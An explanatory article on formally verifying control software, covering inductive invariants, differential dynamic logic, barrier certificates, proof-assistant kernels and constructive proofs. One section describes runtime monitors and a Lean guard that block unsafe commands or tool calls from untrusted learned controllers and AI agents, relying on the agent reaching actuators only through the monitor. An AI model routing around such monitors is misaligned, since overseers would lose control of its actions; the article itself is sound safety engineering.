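# Formal verification of safety invariants and overrides in control software for autonomous AI systems

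## Control software, safety properties and machine-checked proofs

While a machine runs, its control software repeatedly reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to motors, brakes or valves. Formally verifying this software means proving mathematically that a precisely stated condition holds in every run the software can produce. The condition might be that a delivery robot never drives into a wall or that a drone never exceeds a speed limit.

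According to Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2026), computer scientists had a standard way of proving ordinary programs correct by the 1970s, and around 1975 Lamport and a few others began to extend it to programs whose parts run at the same time. In control software, a learned model now often picks the command, and engineers can prove very little about such a model. They therefore prove properties of the software around it, including an override that replaces a dangerous command with a safe one.

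### The control loop as a transition system

In each cycle of a control loop, the software senses, decides and actuates, and then the plant evolves until the next cycle. The plant is the physical system under control and its surroundings, as represented in the model. The software acts only at discrete moments, but the physical system keeps changing between them, so a useful model has to include both.

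Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, write the loop as (ctrl; dyn)\*. Here ctrl is the robot's decision, dyn is the set of differential equations for its motion, the semicolon means "and then", and the star means "repeat any number of times". In their simplest model the decision has three options. The robot may always brake, with deceleration b. If it is already at rest, it may stay there. And it may accelerate at rate A along a new curve, provided that its distance d to the nearest obstacle passes a test:

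d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The term v²/(2b) is the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed v. The remainder accounts for the delay of up to ε seconds before the next decision, during which the robot covers ground and gains speed that it must then lose by braking. For example, a robot moving at 2 m/s with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s needs about 1.31 metres of clearance before it may accelerate, of which 1 metre is the stopping distance from its current speed. If ε had no upper limit, no distance would be enough, because the controller might never run again.

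To prove anything about such a loop, one first models it as a transition system with a set of states S, a set of initial states I within S, and a step relation →, where s → s′ means that one step can lead from s to s′. For the robot, a state records position, heading, speed, acceleration and the position of the obstacles. A run is a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … that begins in I and in which each state leads to the next by a step. A state is reachable if some run contains it. In the robot model, a movement may end at any time up to ε, so the states during a movement are also reachable, and the proof must rule out collisions there too.

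The step relation usually allows several next states from the same state. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and use it to represent what the modeller does not know. An oncoming pedestrian may or may not slow down, so the model contains both steps. A position sensor has an error range, so the model contains a step for every reading within that range. Mitsch and colleagues also leave the robot's own choices partly open, so a better sensor or a faster algorithm does not necessarily require a new proof, as long as its behaviour stays within what the model already allows.

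### Safety and liveness

Requirements on runs come in two basic kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. For example, "the robot never touches a stationary obstacle" is a safety property, and "the robot eventually reaches its waypoint" is a liveness property.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise by treating a property P as a set of infinite sequences of states. A program has the property if all its runs are in the set. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P. In the robot's case, that prefix ends with the collision. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation in P. The robot's arrival is a liveness property because the robot may still arrive however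 long it has stood still.

Software that monitors a machine can therefore, in principle, detect a safety violation when it occurs, whereas no finite observation can refute a pure liveness claim. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness claim into a safety property. For example, "The robot reaches its waypoint within a minute" is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because once a minute has passed without arrival, nothing that happens later can make the claim true.

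Safety proofs use an inductive invariant, a condition that every step preserves, while liveness proofs use a quantity that decreases as the system makes progress and cannot decrease forever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so engineers can prove any property by proving these two parts separately.

A safety proof alone does not show that a robot can do its job. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, a robot that never moves is perfectly safe. Similarly, one that drives at full speed towards its goal trivially satisfies liveness, the requirement that it eventually gets there. Most of their own liveness theorems are weaker than the name suggests. The waypoint theorem establishes that at least one run of the model enters the goal region and that no run overshoots it, so a robot that satisfies the theorem could still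 brake forever at the start. They require every run to arrive only in their models with deadlines. Obstacles make liveness harder to prove, because a pedestrian who keeps stepping into the robot's path can hold it up indefinitely, and the proof has to assume that this does not happen.

### Specifications

A specification is a formal statement of what the software must do and what it may assume. Its writer must settle questions that ordinary language leaves open. For example, "the robot must not collide" doesn't specify whether a robot that is standing still violates the requirement when a cyclist rides into it.

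Mitsch and colleagues define robot safety in several ways. Static safety requires a positive distance to every obstacle and assumes that obstacles never move. Passive safety lets obstacles move, up to a known top speed V, and requires a positive distance only while the robot itself is driving. A robot can meet that requirement and still stop where an approaching vehicle has no room to avoid it. Passive friendly safety therefore also requires the robot to leave others enough space to brake, assuming a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for them. Each of these three properties has its own proof.

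In the logic used to state these requirements, the formula [α]G means that G holds after every run of the program α, so F → [α]G means that if F holds at the start, G holds after every run. The static safety theorem has this form: if the robot starts at rest and clear of obstacles, its distance to every obstacle stays above zero, however often the loop repeats.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

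Proofs about software are long and full of small cases, and people are bad at checking them. Lamport found that as algorithms grew more complicated, the usual style of mathematical proof could no longer ensure that all the details were right. A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and mechanically checks every step. The best-known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle.

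The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks finished proofs and that users have to trust. As the Rocq Prover's manual describes, the user builds a proof with tactics, which are commands that, for example, split a goal into cases or call an automatic solver. The tactics assemble a proof term, an expression in a minimal core language whose type corresponds to the statement of the theorem. The kernel is a type checker that accepts the term only if it has that type. Tactics can be large and buggy, but a faulty tactic can at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects. This use of a small checker inside a much larger tool satisfies what logicians call the de Bruijn criterion.

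Machine checking catches mistakes that experts make. Malecha, Ricketts and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems*, built VeriDrone, a Coq library for proving properties of drones. It includes a proof rule about continuous motion that others had already proved on paper. Several of the team's early adaptations of the rule were unsound for subtle reasons, and the team discovered this only while completing the machine-checked proof.

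Kernels can also contain errors. While verifying parts of Lean's kernel, Carneiro (2026), in *Lean4Lean*, found a soundness bug, an error that could let the kernel accept a false statement. The developers have since fixed it. Rocq has had a series of such errors, which Carneiro attributes to the interaction of many features in its kernel. Independent checkers reduce the risk, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, lists exporting proofs and checking them separately among that system's basic features. The danger is probably slight for a proof that wasn't written to exploit a bug, since a kernel bug does harm only if the proof happens to depend on it. Some verification tools require more trust. Malecha and colleagues note that KeYmaera, the prover that Mitsch and colleagues used, relies on the answers of an external solver called Z3 without checking them.

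### Proof, testing and model checking

Testing runs the software on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with what the engineers expect, so it covers only the runs that somebody tried. A field test of the robot might use a top speed of 2 m/s in a particular corridor, while the theorem leaves the top speed as a symbol and covers every value. The proof takes an arbitrary state that satisfies the invariant and shows that every possible step from it leads to another state that satisfies the invariant. This reasoning applies even when there are infinitely many states.

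When a program runs several processes at once, their operations can interleave in so many orders that tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. Lamport warns that such a program can work for years and then begin to fail often, because a small change to the hardware or operating system produces an order that never occurred before.

Model checking lies between testing and proof. A model checker automatically explores all the runs of a model, but for most concurrent programs it can do so only on small instances, such as three processes instead of three hundred, and engineers must judge whether the small case is representative. Theorem proving covers all sizes and parameter values, but it requires human labour, which Lamport considers too much for most engineers. That may change, since de Moura reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the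 result correct.

The longest record of how proof affects software defects in practice comes from seL4, an operating system kernel (different from the kernel of a proof assistant) whose code has a machine-checked proof that it behaves exactly as its specification states. The project reports no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of code that the proof leaves out, such as the startup code. They still run hundreds of tests for each change, some of which check that the specification matches what they intended. The record of no defects covers only departures from the specification, so an error in the specification itself would not appear in it.

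### Where AI enters

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe vehicles, drones and robots that use large pretrained models to perceive, plan and, increasingly, act. They write that it is hard to prove properties of these models directly because the methods do not scale to networks of that size and nobody has formally specified what an open-ended model should do. They propose monitoring the learned controller while it runs, with a simpler, verified controller ready to take over.

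In the transition system, the learned model is an untrusted controller. It may propose any action, and nobody proves anything about it. VeriDrone's speed monitor is about the simplest example. The existing flight software proposes an acceleration a, and the monitor calculates v + aΔ, the speed the drone would reach from its current speed v by the monitor's next turn, Δ seconds later. If that speed is within the limit, the monitor passes the proposal on. Otherwise it commands zero acceleration. With a limit of 10 m/s, a current speed of 9.5 m/s and Δ = 0.1 s, a proposal of 4 m/s² goes through and one of 6 m/s² does not. The proof does not depend on how the flight software chooses a, so it holds whether that software is a textbook controller or a neural network.

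*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) explains why resting the safety argument entirely on the monitor appeals to people who build with learned components. These components change every few months, and engineers can retrain or replace the model without redoing the argument. One condition is that the model can reach the actuators only through the monitor.

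AI agents that act through software tools fit the same scheme of states, steps and a condition that no step may break, though without differential equations. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places a program written in Lean between a language model and its tools. The state is the contents of a company's database and the conversation history, and a step is a tool call, such as issuing a refund. If a customer-service agent tries to bill an exchange to a gift card not on the customer's account, the program blocks the call.

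### The form of the theorems

Results about all these systems share one form: if these assumptions hold, this condition holds in every reachable state.

| System | Assumptions | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ground robot, static safety (Mitsch and colleagues) | The robot starts at rest and clear of obstacles; obstacles do not move; braking slows the robot at rate b; the next decision comes within ε seconds | The distance to every obstacle is above zero |
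| Drone speed monitor (Malecha and colleagues) | The drone starts within the limit; its speed changes at the commanded acceleration; the monitor runs at least once every Δ seconds | The speed is within the limit |
| Guard for an AI agent (Sankar and colleagues) | The guard's observations match the real database; every consequential tool call passes through the guard | The agent has caused no change that the policy forbids |

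Some results bound the probability that a condition ever fails, instead of proving that it holds in every reachable state. Wan and colleagues do this for machines that observe their own state imperfectly. These bounds depend on assumptions in the same way that the stronger proofs do.

A theorem applies only where those assumptions hold. The seL4 project lists its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. One is that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the project acknowledges that the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. It also advises readers who doubt the proof to worry about the assumptions before the prover. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly argues that when a system checks a proof for each action as it runs, the check does not supply a legitimate specification or establish that the premises about the environment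 are true.

The braking rate b in the robot theorem is an example of such a premise. If an engineer measures b on a dry floor and the robot then crosses a wet one, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that robot. Mitsch and colleagues suggest setting b to the minimum that the brakes' specification guarantees, or to the braking power available on the current ground. Either way, someone has to measure the value outside the proof.

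## Invariants and how their preservation is proved

The inductive invariant on which a safety proof rests is a condition J that meets three obligations:

1. Every initial state satisfies J.
2. If a state s satisfies J and a step leads from s to s′, then s′ also satisfies J.
3. Every state that satisfies J is safe.

By induction, J holds throughout every run, and so does the safety property. The engineer does not have to work out which states the system can reach.

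### Conditions that are true but not inductive

The preservation obligation applies to every state that satisfies J, including states that no run reaches. A condition can therefore be true in every reachable state and still fail to be inductive.

A counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step never equals 5. But "the counter is not 5" is not an inductive invariant, because 3 satisfies it and the step from 3 leads to 5. The remedy is to strengthen the condition by replacing it with one that fewer states satisfy. "The counter is even" holds at 0, remains true when the counter goes up by 2, and rules out 5.

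A preservation proof can fail either because the system can reach the bad state or because the condition is too weak to exclude a starting state that never occurs. The engineer has to examine the state where the proof fails to decide which. If the safety property is true, an inductive invariant always exists, since the set of reachable states meets all three obligations. The hard part is describing that set, or a convenient larger one, in a formula that a prover can work with.

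### A robot that can stop at once

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) proves the safety of a small robot that drives along a corridor. The robot's distance to the nearest obstacle is d, its top speed is V, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. In each cycle the controller may set the speed v to 0 or, if d ≥ εV, to any value between 0 and V. A timer t then restarts from 0, and the plant follows the equations d′ = −v and t′ = 1 for at most ε seconds. The safety property is d ≥ 0.

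In this model, d ≥ 0 is itself an inductive invariant of the loop. The robot starts with d ≥ 0 by assumption, and the condition trivially implies the safety property. That leaves preservation, which needs an argument for each option:

- **Stop.** The speed is 0, so d does not change.
- **Drive.** In a time t of at most ε, the robot covers the distance vt, which is at most εV. The controller may choose this option only if d ≥ εV, so the remaining distance d − vt is at least 0.

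Bohrer and colleagues' robot has a top speed of 25 cm/s and a cycle of at most 0.22 seconds, so the threshold is 5.5 cm. At 6 cm from a wall it may still drive at full speed, but after a full cycle it has half a centimetre left and can only stop. The test is stricter than safety requires. At 5 cm it forbids a speed of 10 cm/s, even though the robot would travel at most 2.2 cm in a cycle. A test of d ≥ εv, where v is the speed the controller picks, would preserve d ≥ 0 by the same argument. The controller's test also appears in the monitor that checks the robot's commands as it runs.

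The condition d ≥ 0 is too weak to serve as an invariant for the motion within a cycle, because a robot with d = 0 and v = 10 cm/s satisfies it and then hits the wall. No run contains that state, but the differential equation alone does not exclude it. Bohrer and colleagues therefore use the stronger condition d ≥ v(ε − t), which means that the robot has enough room to keep driving at speed v until the cycle ends. This condition holds when the timer starts, because the test has just ensured that d ≥ εV. While the robot drives, both sides of the inequality shrink at rate v, so it stays true. Since t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, and therefore d ≥ 0.

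### A robot with inertia

No real robot stops instantly. Bohrer and colleagues' robot needs about 2.5 cm to stop from its top speed, and they build this margin into the sensed distance. For a faster or heavier machine, the model has to include acceleration. Suppose the controller now sets the acceleration a, so that d′ = −v and v′ = a. It may accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and the robot never reverses.

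The condition d ≥ 0 is now useless as an invariant. A robot that is 1 metre from a wall and moving at 20 m/s satisfies it, but with B = 5 m/s² it needs 40 metres to stop. Even the safest available action breaks the condition. Braking from speed v takes v/B seconds and covers v²/(2B), so the invariant has to say that this much room is left:

v² ≤ 2Bd

Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, shows how a proof attempt can uncover such a condition. In the example, a car at position x with velocity v approaches a stoplight at position m, and the goal is to prove that if the car starts before the light and brakes, it stays before the light. Solving the equations of motion turns this into the claim that x + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m for every t ≥ 0, where b is the braking rate. Eliminating t gives v² ≤ 2b(m − x), the same inequality as above. Platzer states that braking keeps the car before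 the light if and only if this inequality holds at the start, so no weaker condition would suffice.

It remains to show that both actions preserve v² ≤ 2Bd. While the robot brakes, the quantity 2Bd − v² changes at the rate −2Bv + 2Bv, which is 0, so the inequality stays true until the robot stands still. Acceleration is safe only if the robot can still stop after a full cycle of it. In ε seconds the speed rises to v + Aε and the robot covers εv + Aε²/2. The invariant must hold for these new values:

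(v + Aε)² ≤ 2B(d − εv − Aε²/2)

Solving for d gives the test that the controller has to make before it accelerates:

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

If the cycle ends early, the robot has gained less speed and covered less ground, so the same test is enough. Mitsch and colleagues use this formula for their ground robot, but with a strict inequality because they require the distance to stay above zero.

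With B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s², v = 20 m/s and ε = 0.1 s, the robot needs 40 metres to stop and another 2.8 to allow for one cycle of acceleration, or about 42.8 metres. If it has exactly that distance and accelerates, it ends the cycle at 20.2 m/s with 40.8 metres left, just enough to stop from that speed.

### Differential dynamic logic

Bohrer and colleagues and Platzer write their models in differential dynamic logic, the logic of the [α]G formulas in which Mitsch and colleagues state their theorems. Its programs combine ordinary assignments, tests and differential equations. The logic has a rule for each way of building a program, and each rule reduces a claim about the whole program to claims about its parts:

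| Program | To prove that G holds after every run, prove that |
|---|---|
| x := e (assign e to x) | G holds with e in place of x |
| ?Q (continue only if Q holds) | Q implies G |
| α ∪ β (run either one) | G holds after every run of α and after every run of β |
| α; β (run α, then β) | after every run of α, G holds after every run of β |
| α* (repeat any number of times) | some J holds at the start, J implies [α]J, and J implies G |

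In KeYmaera X, the prover for this logic, the user or a search procedure supplies the invariant J, and the rule for repetition splits the proof into three branches, one for each obligation of an inductive invariant. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) calls the search for suitable loop invariants a well-known bottleneck. For the corridor robot, J is d ≥ 0. The rule for choice then separates the driving case from the stopping case, and the rule for tests adds the assumption d ≥ εV to the driving case.

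The rule for tests also makes it possible to prove safety vacuously. A failed test discards the run, so if Q can never be true, any claim about what follows ?Q is true. Platzer's survey accidentally gives an example by printing the car's acceleration test with x − m instead of m − x. If A and ε are positive, the printed test can never succeed while the car is before the light. The safety theorem would still be true, but it would describe a car that never accelerates.

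By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no set of rules can prove every true formula of this logic. Platzer proved, however, that every true formula follows from true facts about differential equations alone, so reasoning about loops and choices adds no further incompleteness. Once the rules have removed the programs and the differential equations, a statement about real numbers remains. An algorithm can in principle decide any such statement that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, although Bohrer and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation in practice.

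### Differential invariants

The simplest rule for a differential equation replaces the equation with its solution. That worked for the braking car because its position is a polynomial in time. But even the equations for steady rotation, x′ = y and y′ = −x, have sines and cosines as solutions, which generally fall outside the decidable part of arithmetic.

A differential invariant makes the solution unnecessary. For a quantity p that depends on the state, let p′ be its rate of change as the system follows the equation. One computes p′ by differentiating p and substituting the right-hand sides of the equation. Let Q be the region to which the model confines the motion. The conditions are then:

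- p ≥ 0 stays true if p′ ≥ 0 everywhere in Q, and the same test works for p > 0.
- p = 0 stays true if p′ = 0 everywhere in Q.
- "F and G" stays true if F and G both pass their tests.
- "F or G" also requires both to pass, since otherwise the system could leave F without ever having entered G.

The justification is the mean value theorem, as *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization* (2019) points out. If p fell from zero or above to below zero, p′ would have to be negative somewhere on the way. For the rotating system, Platzer proves that a point outside a circle around the origin stays outside it. The proof uses the rate of change of x² + y², which is 2xy − 2yx = 0, and needs no trigonometry. *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* (2011) explains more generally that this approach is attractive for computation because differential equations are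 simpler than their solutions.

Sometimes p′ has the right sign only because of some other fact about the motion. Platzer's example is the system x′ = (x − 3)⁴ + y⁵, y′ = y², and the claim that x³ ≥ −1 stays true. The rate of change of x³ is 3x²((x − 3)⁴ + y⁵), which could be negative if y were. So one first proves that y⁵ ≥ 0 stays true, which is easy because the rate of change of y⁵ is 5y⁶, then adds y⁵ ≥ 0 to the region Q and proves the original claim inside the smaller region. This step, called a differential cut, resembles proving a lemma first. In ordinary logic, however, lemmas only shorten proofs, whereas Platzer showed that some properties of differential equations cannot be proved in this system without a differential cut.

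Other true properties fail the test for differential invariants. Suppose a robot's speed always equals its remaining distance from a wall, so that d′ = −d. The robot slows down as it approaches the wall and never arrives, so d > 0 stays true, but the test fails because the rate of change of d is always negative. *Scalable Automated Verification for Cyber-Physical Systems in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) uses this equation to show the limits of the method. One solution is to add a differential ghost, which is a variable used only in the proof. Here the ghost y satisfies y′ = y/2 and starts at a value that makes dy² = 1. The rate of change of dy² is −dy² + dy², which is 0, so dy² remains 1. Because y² cannot be negative, d must be positive.

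A ghost that can reach infinity in finite time, such as y with y′ = y², would make the proof unsound, because the proof would cover only the motion before that moment. The Isabelle work also derives Darboux rules, which handle many proofs that would otherwise each need a new ghost. Under one of these rules, p ≥ 0 stays true if p′ ≥ gp for some polynomial g. For the slowing robot, g = −1 is enough.

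### Why checking the boundary is not enough

A proof that a loop preserves J may assume that J holds before the step. For a differential equation, it is not sound in general to check p′ only where the condition holds, or only on its boundary, even though the system has to cross the boundary to leave.

The system x′ = 1 with the candidate x² ≤ 0 shows why this fails. Only x = 0 satisfies the candidate. The rate of change of x² is 2x, which is 0 there, so the state does not seem to leave the set. But x grows steadily from 0, so the candidate is false at every moment after the start. In a loop, the first bad state comes immediately after a good one, and the preservation proof covers the step between them. Continuous time has no first moment after the start, and a derivative of 0 at a single point does not determine what happens next. Here the second derivative of x² is 2, so x² starts to grow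 at once.

The proper rule for differential invariants rejects the candidate because it requires 2x ≤ 0 everywhere, which is false at x = 1. Platzer warns against assuming the condition or its boundary, and gives a two-variable example of the same error, with x′ = 1, y′ = y and the candidate −(x − y)² ≥ 0. If both variables start at 0, y stays at 0 while x increases, so the candidate becomes false.

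Specialists have published errors of this kind. *An Axiomatic Approach to Existence and Liveness for Differential Equations* (2020) gives counterexamples to several published proof rules, including one for differential dynamic logic. Those rules concern liveness rather than safety, but they fail for a similar reason, in subtle cases where the boundary of the permitted region meets the boundary of the goal.

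Proofs of invariance can also be circular. Rouhling (2018), in *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function for the Inverted Pendulum*, checked a published proof about a cart that balances a pole. One step was to show that a set K of states is invariant, on the grounds that an energy-like quantity never increases and so the system cannot leave K. But the formula for the control force contains a divisor that is guaranteed to be nonzero only inside K, so this step assumed the invariance it was meant to establish. Rouhling repaired the proof by first proving a formula for the quantity's rate of change at all times, and the published theorem turned out to be true. The Coq proof still assumes that the equations have unique solutions in K.

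### Barrier certificates

Control engineers usually approach the same problem through barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function p of the state that is at most 0 in every initial state and above 0 in every unsafe state, together with a condition on p′ that keeps the system from passing from one region to the other. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) traces the idea to Prajna and colleagues, who adapted it from the functions that control theorists use to prove stability. Several versions of the condition on p′ are in circulation, and the example x′ = 1 with p = x² separates the sound ones from an unsound one:

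| Condition on p′ | Applied to x′ = 1, p = x² | Does it guarantee that p ≤ 0 stays true? |
|---|---|---|
| p′ ≤ 0 everywhere (convex) | Fails for every x > 0 | Yes |
| p′ ≤ λp everywhere, for some constant λ (exponential) | Fails for small positive x, whatever λ is | Yes |
| p′ < 0 wherever p = 0 | Fails at x = 0 | Yes |
| p′ ≤ 0 wherever p = 0 | Holds, although the system leaves | No |

*Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) correctly describes the condition in the last row as a weaker alternative that allows more functions to serve as certificates, but the condition as stated is unsound because it also accepts x². The gradient of x² vanishes at 0, so its derivative along the flow is zero there whatever the dynamics are. Requiring either a strict inequality or a nonzero gradient of p at every point where p = 0 makes the condition sound.

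The exponential condition works because it implies that p(t) ≤ p(0)e^(λt), which is at most 0 if p(0) is. With a negative λ, p may rise while the system is well inside the safe region, as long as it rises more slowly as it nears the boundary. For the robot with d′ = −d, choosing p = −d and λ = −1 makes p′ and λp both equal to d, so the exponential condition holds, while the convex condition fails. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) concludes that differential invariants are basically as conservative as the convex condition, and that both are more conservative than the exponential one. This comparison concerns the basic differential invariant rule, without cuts or ghosts.

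The convex condition is so called because any weighted average of two certificates that satisfy it is also a certificate. This lets efficient optimisation software search for a certificate, and tools such as *Pegasus* (2020) do so automatically. However, *Barrier Certificates Revisited* stresses that the existence of a certificate is only a sufficient condition for safety, so a system may be safe even if the search finds no suitable polynomial.

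Ghorbal and Sogokon (2020) give two exact characterisations of the sets that a system can never leave. When polynomial inequalities define the set and the differential equations are also polynomial, each characterisation yields an algorithm that can in principle decide whether a given candidate set is invariant, though someone must still propose the candidate.

### Control-invariant sets

Every step that the model permits must preserve an inductive invariant. A set of states is control-invariant under the weaker condition that, in each of its states, the controller has at least one action that keeps the system in the set, whatever the environment does within the model's assumptions. The largest such set inside the safe region contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe forever.

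For the robot with inertia, this largest set consists of the states with v ≥ 0 and v² ≤ 2Bd. A robot in the set can always stay there by braking, but by Platzer's equivalence, a robot outside it will collide even if it brakes immediately. The set is not invariant if acceleration is unrestricted, because a robot with just enough room to stop would leave the set by speeding up. The acceleration test forbids exactly those actions that could take the robot out of the set within a cycle, so v² ≤ 2Bd is an inductive invariant of the loop with the test.

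This also suggests a way to design a controller. The designer first works out the states from which the safest action would still succeed, then permits any other action only if it leads back to such a state. Platzer writes this condition as a formula with one program inside another, which is true if, after every run of up to ε seconds of acceleration, every run of braking keeps the car before the light. A car could not easily evaluate that formula while driving, because it refers to future states, but the equivalent arithmetic test needs only the current speed and distance.

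Selvaraj and colleagues connect loop invariants to control-invariant sets in automated driving. They give conditions that a loop invariant must meet before a proof based on it can be trusted, and show that an invariant strong enough to meet them describes the largest control-invariant set. They want an invariant this strong because a car that never brakes can appear safe if the model wrongly assumes that obstacles always move out of the way.

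### Combining verified modules

A real machine must stay within several limits at once, and proving all of them together from scratch would be wasteful. In *Towards Verification of Hybrid Systems in a Foundational Proof Assistant*, Ricketts, Malecha and colleagues verified two quadcopter modules in Coq, one limiting velocity and one limiting altitude, and ran both on a real quadcopter. In *Modular Deductive Verification of Sampled-Data Systems* (2016), Ricketts, Malecha and Lerner then proved general rules in Coq that let engineers build and verify systems with periodically run controllers in parts. A later dissertation from the same UCSD project applies rules of this kind to the double integrator, where the controller sets the acceleration, as in the braking example. It also reports flight tests.

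Preservation proofs for separate modules are easy to combine. Suppose the velocity module permits only steps that preserve a condition J₁, and the altitude module permits only steps that preserve J₂. Any step that both modules permit preserves both conditions, so the combined system has both invariants without a new proof.

There may be no step that every module permits. Suppose that a quadcopter is climbing towards a ceiling and its altitude module requires it to slow its ascent by at least 2 m/s². Another module, which protects a fragile load, forbids it to slow by more than 1.5 m/s². Each module is correct on its own, but together they permit no command. The preservation proof for the combination is still valid, because it covers only permitted steps and there are none.

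Engineers therefore have to prove progress separately, meaning that in every state that satisfies the joint invariant, all the modules allow at least one common command. This is fairly simple for limits on climbing speed and altitude. Both put an upper bound on upward acceleration, so the controller can obey the lower of the two, provided that the quadcopter can slow its ascent that quickly. When engineers add another module, they can keep the existing preservation proofs and need to prove progress again only for the new combination.

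## What makes a proof constructive and what a controller gains from it

A quadcopter with several verified modules can keep flying only if, in every state that satisfies their joint invariant, there is a command that all the modules allow. This is a claim of existence, as is the requirement that every state in a control-invariant set have a safe action. The controller has to send one particular command to the motors, so a proof that a suitable command exists is not enough unless it also shows how to find one. A constructive proof gives a method for computing whatever the theorem claims to exist, and for making whatever choice it claims to be possible. For example, when two modules each limit upward acceleration, obeying the lower limit is such a method.

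People who verify software also use similar terms in other senses. Software is "correct by construction" if the procedure that generates it guarantees that it meets its specification. Bohrer and colleagues use the phrase for VeriPhy's monitors. KeYmaera X derives each monitor from a model and proves that the model permits every command the monitor accepts. That proof uses classical logic, the ordinary logic of mathematics. Others call a proof constructive because it gives an explicit invariant, such as d ≥ 0 for the corridor robot, although the argument that each step preserves the invariant may be classical.

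Constructive logic restricts the reasoning a proof may use. Most importantly, it does not assume the law of excluded middle, which states that for every statement P, either P or its negation is true.

### Proofs as programs

The Curry-Howard correspondence treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a program of that type. Rocq relies on it, which is why the kernel can check a proof by checking a type, as *Certified Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant Mobile Robots* (2013) explains. Each form of statement corresponds to a form of data or program:

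| Statement | What a constructive proof contains |
|---|---|
| A and B | A proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | A label that names one side, and a proof of that side |
| If A, then B | A program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| For every state s, P(s) | A program that takes s and returns a proof of P(s) |
| There is an action a such that P(a) | A particular action, and a proof that it satisfies P |

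A proof of "for every state in the set there is a safe action" is therefore a program that takes a state and a proof that the state belongs to the set, and returns an action and a proof that the action is safe. For the robot with inertia, the simplest such program always returns "brake". The accompanying proof is the calculation that braking preserves v² ≤ 2Bd.

Another proof of the same theorem returns "accelerate" when the acceleration test succeeds and "brake" when it fails. The two proofs are different controllers, although classical mathematicians can usually treat proofs of the same theorem as interchangeable. A robot that runs the first proof never leaves its starting position.

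Rocq can translate a constructive proof into a program in a language such as OCaml or Haskell. This process, called extraction, keeps the parts of the proof that compute data and deletes the parts that only justify the result. The author has to declare the controller's action as data for extraction to keep it. Rocq puts pure propositions in a separate category, and extraction deletes everything in that category, including the action inside an ordinary "there exists" statement.

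An extracted program may be too slow to use, because a short proof does not necessarily produce a fast program. CoRN's *Coq Repository at Nijmegen* lists the stages in the growth of a large library of constructive mathematics, including a fairly early project on extracting programs for real-number computation and later, separate projects on efficient computation.

### What excluded middle lets a proof skip

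Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and an engineer has proved that the two sides are never both blocked. A classical proof that the robot can get past has two cases. Either the left side is free and the robot goes left, or the left side is blocked and the right side must be free.

Excluded middle makes the argument valid without establishing whether the left side is free, but the robot has to find that out before it can carry the argument out. The answer may depend on something the robot cannot observe, such as where another vehicle will be in three seconds.

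Constructive logic permits a proof by cases if a procedure can determine which case holds. If the robot has a sensor and the model assumes that it always reports correctly whether the left side is free, the same argument becomes constructive and yields a program that reads the sensor and then steers the robot left or right.

### Comparing real numbers

Even a rule as simple as "drive if the distance is at least 5.5 cm, otherwise brake" needs such care, because it contains a case distinction that no program can always make if the distance is an exact real number.

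A program can represent a real number exactly by a procedure that returns, for any requested precision, a fraction within that distance of the number. It can use such procedures to compute sums, products and square roots to any precision, but it cannot always decide whether a number is zero. For any computer program, let x be 2⁻ⁿ if the program halts after exactly n steps and 0 if it never halts. This x can be computed to within 2⁻ᵏ by running the program for k steps. If the program halts in that time, the exact value of x is known, and if it does not, 0 is close enough. But a procedure that could decide whether x is 0 would also decide whether the program ever halts, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that for all programs.

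The usual remedy is to let the two cases overlap. One can prove constructively that every distance d is either at least 5.5 cm or at most 5.6 cm, but not that every d is either at least 5.5 cm or less than 5.5 cm. The program computes d to within 0.05 cm. If the result is 5.55 cm or more, d is at least 5.5 cm and the robot may drive. Otherwise d is below 5.6 cm and the robot brakes. When d is between 5.5 and 5.6 cm, two computations of the same distance can lead to different actions because their approximations can differ. This is still safe because the robot may always brake, but it sometimes stops up to a millimetre earlier than necessary.

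This works only if the two actions' safe ranges overlap by some margin. Suppose that a vehicle can safely pass an obstacle on the left if its sideways offset y is 0 or more, and on the right if y is 0 or less. In classical logic, one of the two sides is always safe, but no program can choose correctly for every exact y, because near 0 it would have to determine the sign of y. The lack of a constructive proof points to a real weakness in the design, since a vehicle with a slightly inaccurate sensor has the same difficulty. Engineers could, for example, make the vehicle slow down so that both sides are safe whenever y is within 10 cm of 0.

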